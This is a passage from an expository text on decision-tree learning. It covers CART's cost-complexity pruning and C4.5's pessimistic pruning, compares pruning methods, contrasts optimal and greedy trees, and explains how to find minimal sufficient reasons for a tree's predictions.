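      |-- leaf (10, 62)
      |-- F (20, 8)
           |-- leaf (18, 5)
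           |-- leaf (2, 3)
```

The split at B hardly changes the proportions and has a Gini gain of only 0.003, but it makes the splits at D and E possible. Together, the three splits reduce the errors among B's 100 borrowers from 40 to 8. The split at F has a Gini gain of 0.043, about 13 times as large, but it removes only one error and no further splits follow it. Any minimum gain high enough to exclude the split at F would also exclude the one at B and the useful splits below it.

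CART grows the tree fully before pruning because the value of a split with a small gain depends on the splits below it. The exclusive-or problem is the extreme case, since the first split has no gain at all. If the tree keeps growing but splits on irrelevant attributes, pruning can cut it back to the root, as Esposito and colleagues point out, whereas pruning would keep a tree that had found the real pattern.

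### A price for each leaf

CART's method is *cost-complexity pruning*, which charges a tree for its errors and for its leaves. Let R(T) be the share of all training cases that tree T misclassifies, and let α be the price of one leaf:

```
cost of T = R(T) + α × (number of leaves)
```

Now take a node t with a branch T_t below it that has L leaves. Keeping the branch contributes R(T_t) + αL to the cost of the tree, and replacing it by a single leaf contributes R(t) + α. The two are equal when α has this value:

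```
g(t) = ( R(t) - R(T_t) ) / ( L - 1 )
```

So g(t) is the number of errors the branch prevents per extra leaf, as a share of all training cases. If the penalty per leaf is higher than g(t), the branch adds more in penalties than it removes in errors. The node with the lowest g(t) is the *weakest link*, because its branch is the first to stop being worth keeping as the penalty rises.

In the borrowers' tree, the branch below F prevents one error with one extra leaf, so g(F) is 1/200, or 0.005. The branch below B prevents 32 errors with three extra leaves, so g(B) is 0.053, even though B's own split prevents none. The other values of g are 0.054 for A, 0.033 for C, 0.070 for D and 0.090 for E.

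F is the weakest link, so CART makes it a leaf and recalculates the values for the nodes above it. C rises to 0.060 because the average for its branch no longer includes the poor split at F. B is now the weakest link, and cutting there removes the splits at B, D and E together. CART repeats this until only the root is left.

| Tree | Leaves | Training errors | Cheapest when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
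| Full tree | 7 | 25 | below 0.005 |
| F made a leaf | 6 | 26 | 0.005 to 0.053 |
| B also made a leaf | 3 | 58 | 0.053 to 0.060 |
| C also made a leaf | 2 | 70 | 0.060 to 0.100 |
| Root only | 1 | 90 | above 0.100 |

Each tree is a pruned version of the one before, so the sequence is *nested*. For any penalty per leaf, one of these trees has the lowest sum of training error and leaf penalties among all the trees that pruning could produce. CART therefore compares five trees instead of every possible combination of cuts.

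Before raising the penalty per leaf above zero, CART prunes every branch that doesn't reduce training errors. This brings back a problem that Gini impurity avoided while the tree was growing, because counting errors gives no credit to a split that separates groups by risk without changing the predictions. The earlier test that separated borrowers with default rates of 1% and 19% is such a split, so CART removes it unless a split further down reduces errors. C4.5 also removes it, because its formula gives about 109 expected errors with the split and 107 without it. A lender could then no longer read each group's risk from the tree.

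### Choosing the price

Training errors can't determine the price, because they are always lowest for the full tree. If there are plenty of data, CART can set some cases aside and choose the tree in the sequence that makes the fewest errors on them. Otherwise it uses cross-validation:

1. Divide the training cases into, say, ten parts.
2. Grow ten auxiliary trees, leaving out a different part each time, and find the pruning sequence of each.
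3. For each tree in the main sequence, take a typical price from the range in which it is cheapest. CART uses the geometric mean of the two ends, which for the six-leaf tree is √(0.005 × 0.053), or about 0.016.
4. Prune the ten auxiliary trees at that price, and count their errors on the parts left out.
5. Choose the main tree whose price gives the fewest errors.

The auxiliary trees may have different splits from the main tree, but the procedure assumes that trees pruned with the same penalty per leaf have about the same true error. Esposito and colleagues see no theoretical reason for this assumption and warn that it introduces unpredictable bias. Van der Linden and colleagues nevertheless describe tuning this penalty as the standard method for greedy trees.

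Several trees in the sequence often have nearly the same estimated error, so a slightly different sample could lead to the selection of a tree of quite different size. To reduce this instability, CART's inventors proposed the *one-standard-error rule*, which picks the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the error e is estimated from N cases, its standard error is √(e(1 − e)/N).

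Suppose cross-validation gives errors of 16.0% for the seven-leaf tree, 16.5% for the six-leaf tree and 31% for the three-leaf tree. The standard error of the lowest figure is √(0.16 × 0.84/200), or 2.6 percentage points. The one-standard-error rule therefore picks the six-leaf tree, the smallest with an error of no more than 18.6%.

This rule is the closest thing in standard CART to a preference for simple trees, but the preference weakens as the number of cases grows. With 20,000 cases, the standard error in this example would be 0.26 points, and the rule would accept a smaller tree only if its estimated error were within that distance of the lowest. The standard error formula also assumes that errors are independent, but cross-validation errors are not.

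### C4.5's pessimistic estimate

C4.5 uses all its training cases for both growing and pruning, and corrects for the optimism of training errors with a formula. If a leaf holds N training cases and misclassifies E of them, C4.5 asks how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It takes the rate p at which E or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only 25%:

```
P( E or fewer errors in N cases, each with error probability p ) = 0.25
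```

This rate is the upper confidence limit, and multiplying it by N gives the leaf's predicted errors. For a leaf with no training errors, the equation becomes (1 − p)^N = 0.25, so p = 1 − 0.25^(1/N).

Quinlan's 1993 book on C4.5 works through a branch with three leaves, which hold 6, 9 and 1 cases and make no errors on them:

| Leaf | Upper limit | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cases, no errors | 0.206 | 1.24 |
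| 9 cases, no errors | 0.143 | 1.28 |
| 1 case, no errors | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| Whole branch | | 3.27 |
| Single leaf instead: 16 cases, one error | 0.157 | 2.51 |

The single leaf makes one more training error, but its predicted number of errors is lower, so C4.5 cuts the branch. (Solving the equation exactly gives 2.55 for the single leaf. Quinlan's figure of 2.51 apparently comes from an approximation in the program, and the decision is the same either way.)

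In effect, this formula also penalizes each leaf. The penalty for a pure leaf is 0.75 errors if it holds one case, and rises towards 1.39 for very large leaves. A confidence level below 25% raises the error limits and makes C4.5 prune more. Unlike CART's penalty, the confidence level stays the same for every dataset unless the user changes it.

The confidence limit is only a heuristic. It would be valid if the cases at a leaf were a random sample that had played no part in building the tree, but C4.5 chose its tests because they separated those cases well. Quinlan conceded that the assumption does not hold. The formula raises the error estimate for both a branch and the single leaf that would replace it, so part of the increase cancels out when the two are compared. Esposito and colleagues give this as the reason C4.5 prunes less severely than Quinlan expected.

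C4.5's formula for predicted errors does not adjust for how many tests the program tried, so pruning can keep a split that separates the classes only by chance. With four cases, two from each class, a split into two pure pairs has 2.0 predicted errors, against about 3.0 for a single leaf, so C4.5 keeps the split. A useless attribute that divides the four cases evenly has a one-in-three chance of separating the classes perfectly. With ten such attributes, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one does so is 98%.

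C4.5's second way to simplify a tree is called *subtree raising* or grafting. Working upwards from the leaves, it compares the predicted errors at each node from keeping the branch, replacing it with a leaf, or replacing it with the largest branch directly below. Suppose a node tests a useless attribute and sends 90 of its 100 cases to a branch with a good test. Replacing the node with a leaf would remove both tests, while raising the branch removes only the useless test and sends the other ten cases through the good one too.

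Raising can therefore remove useless tests near the root, like those that survived pruning in Liu and White's experiments. It also makes the tree easier to read, because every path through the raised branch becomes one test shorter.

### Which methods leave trees too large

In 1989 Mingers compared five pruning methods as well as his ten splitting measures. Critical-value, cost-complexity and reduced-error pruning did well, while the other two could cause problems. He also concluded that methods that prune with a separate set of cases do better than the rest. Esposito and colleagues objected that his design gave those methods extra data.

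Their own comparison covered 3,375 pruning runs on trees grown by C4.5, with 25 random divisions of nearly every data set. Each method had the same 70% of the cases, but methods that needed a separate pruning set had to take it from that share, leaving 49% of all cases for growing the tree.

To judge the size of the pruned trees, Esposito and colleagues compared them with an ideal tree for each data set. They made it by *reduced-error pruning*, which works upwards from the leaves and replaces a branch with a single leaf whenever that would cause no more errors on a separate set of cases. They proved that this finds the smallest of the most accurate pruned trees for that set. They used the test cases themselves as the set, so no real method could be expected to beat the ideal tree. Unpruned trees grown on 49% of the cases had from 1.5 times (iris data) to 7.7 times (heart patients from Long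 Beach) as many leaves as the ideal tree.

| Method | What it cuts | Resulting trees |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-error | Branches that save no errors on separate cases | Too small |
| Cost-complexity with the one-standard-error rule | Weakest links, up to the smallest tree with nearly the lowest error | Too small |
| Cost-complexity, lowest cross-validated error | Weakest links, up to the tree with the lowest error | No clear tendency |
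| Pessimistic (a forerunner of C4.5's method) | Branches that save too few errors after a charge of half an error per leaf | No clear tendency |
| Error-based (C4.5) | Branches with more predicted errors than a leaf or a raised branch | Too large |
| Minimum-error | Branches that save nothing once estimates move towards the overall class proportions | Too large |
| Critical-value | Branches in which no test scores above a threshold | Too large |

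The conclusion about C4.5 is the least certain, because the ideal trees did not allow for subtree raising. Critical-value pruning had trouble with tests that separate the classes perfectly. These tests are most common just above the leaves and can have a gain ratio of 1, the maximum, in which case no threshold can remove them without removing the whole tree. On two data sets, the method did not prune at all.

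Rokach and Maimon count pessimistic pruning among the methods that leave trees too large, and the tree with 990 leaves shows how it can fail. The method counts half an error per leaf, which gives the tree 495 errors, and then adds the standard error, which raises the total to 511. A single leaf would have 512.5 errors, so the method does not replace the tree with one, even though none of the tree's splits reflect a real pattern.

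The pruning methods differed less in accuracy than in tree size. Pruning rarely made predictions worse, except on the faulty digits, where several methods did. Cost-complexity pruning without the one-standard-error rule, pessimistic pruning and C4.5's method performed about equally well. Cross-validation with the rule lowered accuracy most often, yet it beat C4.5's method on four data sets. Pruning improved accuracy mainly where one class was much more common than the others. Elsewhere it usually left accuracy about the same but made the tree smaller and therefore easier to read.

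*The effects of pruning methods on the predictive accuracy* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1999), a later study by the same researchers, used cross-validation on 14 data sets and confirmed most of these conclusions. *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning* (Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal, 1995) applied the minimum description length principle and reported good accuracy and small trees in a comparison with three other methods. Quinlan later based his penalty for thresholds on the same principle.

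In *Intermediate Decision Trees*, Holder tested C4.5 on 66 data sets, with its two main settings tuned for the pruned tree. Pruning significantly reduced the error on 32 of them and significantly increased it on seven. Holder also truncated the full tree after a certain number of splits, counted level by level from the root. The best truncated tree did better than C4.5's pruned tree on 46 data sets and worse on five.

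A good stopping point often exists, but it is hard to find in advance. In that comparison, Holder seems to have used the test cases to find the best cut-off, since the chosen tree never did worse than the full one. When Holder estimated the number of splits by cross-validation instead, C4.5's pruning did better on most of the data sets.

### Pruning a tree that is already correct

All these methods limit the lower parts of a tree because those parts may reflect noise. The chess tree that baffled Michie's experts was entirely correct, so any cut that changed a prediction would have introduced errors. A method designed for accuracy should leave such a tree at full size, however hard it is to understand.

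In 1994, Marko Bohanec and Ivan Bratko started from a tree that describes a concept correctly and looked for the smallest pruned version that still agrees with it to a chosen degree, such as 95%. They accepted some errors to get a description that people can follow. Esposito and colleagues note that Bohanec and Bratko did not expect significant gains in accuracy from this pruning.

The OPT algorithm finds a series of pruned trees of decreasing size, each with the fewest errors possible for its size. It works upwards from the leaves. For each node, it records the fewest errors that the branch starting there can make with one leaf, two leaves and so on. At the node above, it tries every way of dividing a given number of leaves between the branches and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Its running time grows with the square of the number of leaves in the original tree.

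The same calculation on the borrowers' tree, counting training errors, fills the gaps in CART's sequence:

| Leaves | Fewest training errors | In CART's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | yes |
| 6 | 26 | yes |
| 5 | 38 | no |
| 4 | 52 | no |
| 3 | 58 | yes |
| 2 | 70 | yes |
| 1 | 90 | yes |

Someone who wanted at most five leaves would get a three-leaf tree with 58 errors from CART, although a five-leaf tree with 38 errors exists. CART skips that tree because no penalty per leaf gives it the lowest total of errors plus penalties. OPT can still only prune the tree it receives, so it can't replace a poor split with a better one.

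### Limiting what people have to read

Standard pruning produces a readable tree only if the most accurate tree happens to be small. For Quinlan's data on printed letters, even the pruned trees were very large. More data does not solve the problem. Catlett found in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* that trees built from very large training sets were larger and more accurate than those built from big subsets of the same data, although the extra size accounted for only part of the improvement.

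Pruning for accuracy can also leave a reader with too little information. In data on Swiss heart patients, only 6.5% of the cases belonged to the smaller class, and C4.5 could not identify them adequately. Some pruning methods cut the tree down to the root, which improved accuracy. The resulting single leaf is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the attributes relate to the disease.

A depth limit directly caps the number of tests a reader must follow to reach a prediction. With two-way tests, a limit of four allows at most 16 leaves, whatever the data. Such a limit can severely reduce accuracy. For example, a tree with 16 leaves can predict at most 16 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, so if all the letters are equally common, it misclassifies at least 38% of cases.

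A depth limit also applies regardless of how useful each split is. Limiting the borrowers' tree to a depth of two tests would remove the poor split at F, but also the valuable ones at D and E. The resulting tree would have four leaves and make 58 errors, six more than the best pruned tree of that size. It would also keep the split at B, which saves no errors on its own, so people would have to read a test that never changes the prediction.

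## How greedy trees compare with optimal trees

Pruning can remove a poor split, but it cannot put a better one in its place. An *optimal tree* comes from a search over whole trees. The program is given an objective, usually the number of training errors, and finds the tree with the best value among all trees within a size limit. Many programs also charge for each leaf, so they minimise this cost:

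```
share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves),  with depth at most d
```

CART's pruning criterion is a tree's training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. CART minimises this over the pruned versions of a single greedy tree, whereas an optimal method minimises it over every tree within the permitted depth. "Optimal" refers only to the training cases, so an optimal tree can still make more errors on new cases than a greedy one.

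### Why finding the best tree is hard

No known method finds the best tree quickly for every data set, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Hyafil and Rivest (1976) showed in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* that such a method would also give a fast way to solve the exact-cover problem, and with it a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Finding the best tree is therefore *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in this family.

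Their proof concerns the task of identifying an unknown object with yes-or-no tests. The blog entry *Decision Tree* outlines the construction. As a small example, take six objects, numbered 1 to 6, and a list of triples such as {1, 2, 3}. The exact-cover problem asks whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once. Now add three objects that belong to no triple, and let each test ask either whether the unknown object is in a particular triple or whether it is a particular object. In any tree, the lengths of the paths to all nine objects add up to at least 30. If the list contains {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, a tree that asks about these triples first reaches 30, but if it contains only {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the best total is 31. Anyone who could always find the tree with the smallest total could therefore also tell whether an exact cover exists, however long the list.

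According to *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025), it is NP-hard to decide whether a tree of a given size or depth can represent a data set. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, it is intractable even to find a small tree that does slightly better than guessing, even when some small tree classifies the data perfectly. Greedy methods avoid this difficulty by giving up any guarantee that their trees are close to optimal. Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that greedy trees can need arbitrarily more tests than the best ones.

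### How programs search shallow trees

With 50 two-valued attributes, there are about 1.5 × 10^25 ways to fill a tree with four complete levels of tests. *Dynamic programming* makes the search for the best tree manageable by solving each part of the problem once and reusing the answer. It can solve the two branches below a test separately because the best tests for one branch do not depend on the tests in the other. It can reuse answers because the cases with A = 1 and B = 0 form the same group whether the tree tests A or B first. Up to four test outcomes on 50 attributes define only about 3.8 million such groups.

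The program can skip many of these groups by using bounds. Suppose a tree's score is its number of errors plus ten for each leaf, and lower scores are better. The program has already found a tree that starts with attribute A, makes 60 errors and has four leaves, for a score of 100. It then tries B at the root and finds that the left branch will add at least 95, whatever tests follow. The right branch needs at least one leaf, which adds ten. No tree that starts with B can score below 105, so the program drops B without searching the right branch.

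Van der Linden and colleagues timed one program of this type, STreeD, on artificial data. These are the approximate times for trees of depth four:

| Two-valued attributes | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 100 | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 150 | seconds | minutes | minutes |
| 200 | seconds | minutes | over two hours |
| 250 | minutes | minutes | over two hours |
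| 300 | minutes | over two hours | over two hours |

At depth three, every combination in the table took minutes at most. Running time depends less on the number of cases than on the number of attributes and the depth. With 300 attributes instead of 50, combinations of up to four outcomes define more than five billion groups. Van der Linden and colleagues consider optimal trees hard to learn beyond a depth of about five.

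STreeD must first turn each numeric attribute into a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is at most 36,000, so fifty two-valued attributes may represent only five of the original ones. ConTree, a newer program, searches the original thresholds instead. With a 24-hour limit and a maximum depth of four, it failed to finish on 17 of 109 data sets.

### The dispute over one or two percentage points

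Before such programs existed, researchers could not compute optimal trees for thousands of data sets. Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Decision Tree Induction*, avoided this problem by generating random balanced trees. They gave neighbouring leaves different classes so that no smaller tree could represent the same regions. They then drew training cases from each tree and used greedy search to try to recover it. The table gives averages for samples of 1,000 cases with two numeric attributes and no errors in the data.

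| Leaves, optimal | Leaves, greedy | Accuracy, greedy | Depth, optimal | Depth, greedy | Tests per case, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8 | 99.5% | 3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 98.7% | 4 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 40.4 | 97.2% | 5 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 71.7 | 94.3% | 6 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

The greedy trees had up to about 30% more leaves, and their longest paths were up to nearly twice as long. Yet the average case went through no more tests than in the optimal tree, presumably because greedy search tends to separate large regions early, so few cases follow the long paths. The splitting criterion made no significant difference. These results suggest that greedy trees are not much worse than optimal ones, but most experiments used only two attributes. With 12 attributes, the greedy trees grew from 20.7 to 25.4 leaves when the optimal tree had 16.

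In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn compared CART with optimal trees on real data. They wrote the search for the best tree as a *mixed-integer programme*, a set of equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They reported that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART on new cases. In 2021, Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often did better than the optimal methods, and questioned whether trees that did worse than CART should be called optimal.

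The two groups gave CART different depth limits. Bertsimas and Dunn gave it the same maximum depth as their own method, at most four. When they raised CART's limit to ten, CART did very slightly better than their trees of depth four. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to a depth of 30, but took the results for Bertsimas and Dunn's method from the original experiments. They also ran a second optimal method, GOSDT, with such a high penalty per leaf that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed these and other comparisons and concluded that the depth limit was the main reason for the conflict.

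### The same comparison on 109 data sets

Van der Linden and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They used 109 two-class data sets with 250 to about 89,000 cases each. Both methods worked with the same simplified attributes, with ten thresholds for each numeric attribute and a yes-or-no question for each category. The researchers used cross-validation to choose the number of tests in the optimal trees and the penalty per leaf in CART.

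At the same maximum depth, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases than the greedy trees by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. All three differences were statistically significant. The gap can be much larger on individual data sets. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which it reached 10 points.

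Without a depth limit, CART had the highest average accuracy, marginally above that of optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. So Bertsimas and Dunn's figure holds if both methods have the same depth limit, and Zharmagambetov and colleagues were right that CART can match optimal trees if the size of the tree doesn't matter.

Two further checks gave weaker results. On the 92 data sets that ConTree could solve with the original numeric attributes, optimal trees were ahead by 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, but the difference was not significant in a test based on the methods' ranks. When van der Linden and colleagues gave both classes equal weight in the objective, optimal trees of depth five were 0.9 points better on average, but CART had the better average rank. A few large gains had raised the optimal trees' average.

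The source of the extra leaves is clearer in artificial data. Van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from trees with eight leaves and a depth of three. With more than 1,000 cases, both methods classified new cases perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves and the optimal method used eight. CART had found the true splits and added unnecessary ones. When the researchers limited CART to the true depth of three, its accuracy stayed at about 98% regardless of the number of cases, and it did not recover the true tree even with a limit of four. Adding irrelevant attributes made CART less accurate but did not affect the optimal trees.

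When a weighted sum of the attributes determined the class, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the small optimal trees, but it needed a much larger tree. A small tree divides the attribute space into a few boxes, which can only roughly approximate a sloping boundary.

These experiments didn't test whether people could understand the trees, so leaf count is only a proxy for interpretability. A fivefold difference in size probably matters to a reader, but it is less clear that a tree with eight leaves is easier to understand than one with 11.

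### Why optimal trees should not minimise Gini impurity

Greedy methods need a criterion such as Gini impurity or entropy because the error rate often gives a useful split a score of zero. Van der Linden and colleagues tested seven objectives with both CART and the optimal method at depth four. CART did significantly better with Gini impurity, entropy and other strictly concave measures than with the error rate. The optimal method, however, was more accurate on new cases when it minimised training errors directly than when it used the concave measures.

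An example with 800 cases, 400 from each class, shows how the measures can conflict. One tree has leaves with (300, 100) and (100, 300) cases from the two classes, and another has leaves with (400, 230) and (0, 170):

| Leaves | Errors | Weighted Gini impurity | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 100) and (100, 300) | 200 | 0.375 | 0.811 |
| (400, 230) and (0, 170) | 230 | 0.365 | 0.746 |

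Both Gini impurity and entropy favour the second tree, although it makes 30 more errors. The pure group could be a promising start while a greedy tree is still growing, but a finished tree has no further splits. An optimal search compares only finished trees, so it doesn't need a measure that rewards promising intermediate steps.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that strict concavity matters only because greedy search requires it. But they judged the trees by accuracy, and the lender who wants to separate borrowers with default rates of 1% and 19% should instead choose an objective that rewards good estimates of risk. Optimal methods can optimise the chosen objective directly, whereas greedy methods need a splitting criterion that happens to lead towards it.

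### What happens with more data

Murthy and Salzberg observed that greedy trees became more accurate and reliable as the number of error-free training cases grew. In 2023, Vinícius Costa and Carlos Pedreira suggested that the gap between greedy and optimal trees might therefore close with enough data. But Tim Oates and David Jensen had reported in 1997 that, with more data, greedy trees kept growing but did not become much more accurate.

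Van der Linden and colleagues tested both ideas on three large data sets, Electricity, Covertype and Higgs, the last of which has 940,160 cases. They limited the optimal trees to a depth of three and ran CART both with and without this limit.

With the limit, CART soon stopped improving and the gap remained. Once there are enough cases to identify the split with the highest gain, adding more doesn't change the greedy choice, even if another split would lead to a better tree. Without the limit, CART became much more accurate as the data grew, contrary to Oates and Jensen's finding, and eventually overtook the optimal trees. Its trees also grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Catlett had also seen trees become both larger and more accurate.

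On the Electricity data, the two methods had about the same accuracy with 10,000 training cases, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than 100. The smaller tree is much easier to read. However, the optimal tree was limited to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, so it could not have grown with the data. The result shows that a tree with eight well-chosen leaves can be about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than 100, but it doesn't show that optimal trees stay small without a depth limit.

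An optimal method produces a small tree only if its objective rewards small size or its limits require it. Siegfried Nijssen and Elisa Fromont's DL8, published in 2007, minimised errors with a minimum number of cases per leaf but no limit on depth. With the same minimum and the same simplified attributes, it was significantly more accurate than J48, the implementation of C4.5, on nine of 20 data sets and less accurate on one, but its trees were 1.5 times as large. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* cites benchmark results in which allowing a few misclassified cases made the optimal tree substantially smaller.

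### Whether optimal trees overfit

Thomas Dietterich objected in 1995 that optimal trees are more likely to fit noise. This is the multiple comparisons problem applied to whole trees, since an exhaustive search considers far more trees than a greedy one.

The objection is correct when tree size is fixed. When van der Linden and colleagues tuned neither method, optimal trees of depth three trained on small samples from the three large data sets did worse on new cases than CART trees of the same depth. When they chose the size by cross-validation, the optimal trees were consistently better. Several earlier comparisons had tuned CART but not the optimal method, which would make optimal trees seem unusually prone to overfitting.

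Van der Linden and colleagues also added noise to the artificial data from eight-leaf trees, either by changing the attribute values or by reversing the classes of up to half the training cases. The tuned optimal trees remained more accurate than CART's, whether or not CART had a depth limit. When many classes were reversed, CART without a depth limit was the least accurate and grew much larger trees. A rule similar to the one-standard-error rule reduced this growth but lowered CART's accuracy in other experiments.

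*Efficient Subgroup Analysis via Optimal Trees with Global Parameter Fusion* (2026) gives a theoretical argument in the same direction for regression trees, deriving upper bounds on the expected error of both greedy and optimal trees. CART's bound has an extra term that disappears only as the depth grows without limit, while another term roughly doubles with each extra level because there are more leaves to estimate. CART therefore has to grow deep and risk overfitting to get close to the true pattern, whereas an optimal tree can get close at a fixed depth. These are upper bounds that rest on technical assumptions, so they do not show how large the difference is in practice.

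### Searching near the root and splitting greedily below

Some newer methods search only where a greedy choice does the most damage. Babbar and colleagues found that near-optimal trees often use the greedy choice close to the leaves but depart from it near the root. Their program SPLIT exploits this as follows:

1. Choose a *lookahead depth*, such as two levels of a five-level tree.
2. Try all combinations of tests down to that depth, using bounds to rule out poor ones.
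3. Complete each combination greedily, and score the whole tree by its errors and its number of leaves.
4. Keep the best combination, and replace its greedy lower branches with optimal ones.

The last step searches only the branches of a single tree, so it takes much less computation than a full search. On bicycle-hire data, with a maximum depth of five, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about ten, with a similar balance between the number of leaves and errors on new cases. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, took about one second. It searches one level, completes the tree greedily, keeps the first test and repeats the process in each branch. LicketySPLIT's running time grows with the square of the number of attributes, whereas CART's grows linearly.

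SPLIT and LicketySPLIT can both solve the exclusive-or problem because they score a test of A only after completing the tree with a test of B, which separates the classes. When the class depends on the parity of three attributes, LicketySPLIT fails because a greedy search still finds no gain after the first test. SPLIT with a lookahead depth of two succeeds.

Older lookahead methods had a poor reputation. In *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, Murthy and Salzberg (1995) found that looking one step further produced trees no more accurate than greedy ones, and sometimes larger and less accurate. Those methods looked for the lowest impurity one step later, which need not lead to a better finished tree. SPLIT scores complete trees instead, and Babbar and colleagues prove that its training score is never worse than that of a greedy tree built with entropy under the same limits,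 though this guarantee does not extend to new cases.

Another approach is to stop an optimal search early. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that, with ordinary dynamic programming, an interrupted search may return an incomplete or unbalanced tree that is worse than a greedy one. Anytime methods order the search so that a good tree is available early and improves with more time. *Literati* (2026), a recent example, still guarantees an optimal tree if the search finishes.

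Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, keep trees shallow by letting each test divide a numeric attribute into several intervals. A single test might sort incomes into low, middle and high. The method adjusts all the tests together by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks, and the resulting tree is not proven to be optimal. Among single trees with the same depth limit, its trees had the best average rank and the highest average accuracy across 21 data sets, with both classes weighted equally.

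The trees with three branches per test also had more leaves than the trees they outperformed. At depth four, such a tree can have up to 81 leaves, compared with 16 for a tree with two-way tests. Park and colleagues accept this because people usually examine one prediction at a time, so they consider path length a better measure of the effort involved. Van der Linden and colleagues and Babbar and colleagues count leaves instead, which suits a reader who wants to understand the whole tree. The two measures can rank the same pair of trees in opposite orders.

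## Whether a path gives the reason for a decision

Measuring a tree by the length of its paths assumes that people need to read a whole path to understand a prediction. A path is always sufficient for its prediction, because every case that has the same test results reaches the same leaf, but it may contain tests that the prediction does not need.

The smallest example has two attributes, A and B, and the class is "yes" if either of them is 1:

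```
A?
 |-- 1 --> yes
 |-- 0 --> B?
            |-- 1 --> yes
            |-- 0 --> no
```

A case with A = 0 and B = 1 follows the path "A = 0 and B = 1", but B = 1 alone determines the answer, since the tree predicts "yes" for every case with B = 1. The path includes A only because the tree tests A first.

A path can even include an unnecessary test whose result counts against the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a recent default or high debts, and the tree tests for a recent default first. An applicant refused for high debts alone then follows the path "no recent default and high debts". This is an odd reason for refusal, because having no recent default counts in the applicant's favour.

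### Minimal sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of conditions on a case's attributes that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other attributes. It is *minimal* if dropping any one of the conditions would break the guarantee. For the case above, "A = 0 and B = 1" is sufficient, but only "B = 1" is minimal.

A case can have several minimal reasons. If A and B are both 1, the path is "A = 1", but "B = 1" is also a minimal reason, even though the path doesn't test B. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) therefore distinguishes reasons that use only the tests on the path from reasons that can use any of the case's values.

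A program can find a minimal reason within a path by dropping one attribute at a time:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Drop every condition on one attribute, and find all the leaves that a case meeting the remaining conditions could reach.
3. If all these leaves have the same class as the original one, leave the attribute out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other attributes on the path.

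In CART's seven-leaf tree for the weather data, a sunny, windy morning with normal humidity reaches a P leaf after four tests. Without the condition on wind, the morning could reach two leaves, both P, so wind is unnecessary. If we also drop humidity, the morning could reach the N leaf for sunny mornings with high humidity. If we drop outlook instead, it could reach the N leaf for rainy, windy mornings. The minimal reason is therefore "sunny and normal humidity".

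The table gives the result for all seven paths.

| Path in the CART tree | Class | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | P | overcast |
| not overcast, high humidity, sunny | N | sunny, high humidity |
| not overcast, high humidity, rain, windy | N | rain, windy |
| not overcast, high humidity, rain, not windy | P | rain, not windy |
| not overcast, normal humidity, not windy | P | normal humidity, not windy |
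| not overcast, normal humidity, windy, sunny | P | sunny, normal humidity |
| not overcast, normal humidity, windy, rain | N | rain, windy |

Five of the seven paths test an attribute that is unnecessary for the prediction, but none of the five paths in C4.5's tree for the same data does.

One pass through the attributes is enough to reduce a sufficient reason to a minimal one. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that if a sufficient reason is not minimal, some single condition can be removed and the rest will still guarantee the decision. A condition that can't be removed at one step can't be removed later either, because removing other conditions can only make more leaves reachable.

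### Why the shortest reason is harder to find

A minimal reason can be longer than the shortest one. Izza and colleagues give an example with four attributes, here called A, B, C and D, and a case in which all four are 1. To guarantee the prediction, a reason has to rule out all three leaves with the other class. Either A or B rules out the first leaf, either A or D rules out the second, and only C rules out the third. "A and C" is a sufficient reason, and so is "B, C and D". Both are minimal, but a program that drops A first would end up with the longer one.

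Checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is easy, but finding the shortest one means finding the smallest set of values that rules out every leaf with a different class, and the number of possible sets doubles with each extra attribute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a case has a sufficient reason with at most a given number of values is NP-complete, even for a decision tree.

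The difficulty matters mostly for large trees. The attributes on a six-attribute path have only 64 subsets, so a program can check them all and find the shortest reason within that path. Searching over all the attributes in a tree with thousands of leaves may take too long to be practical.

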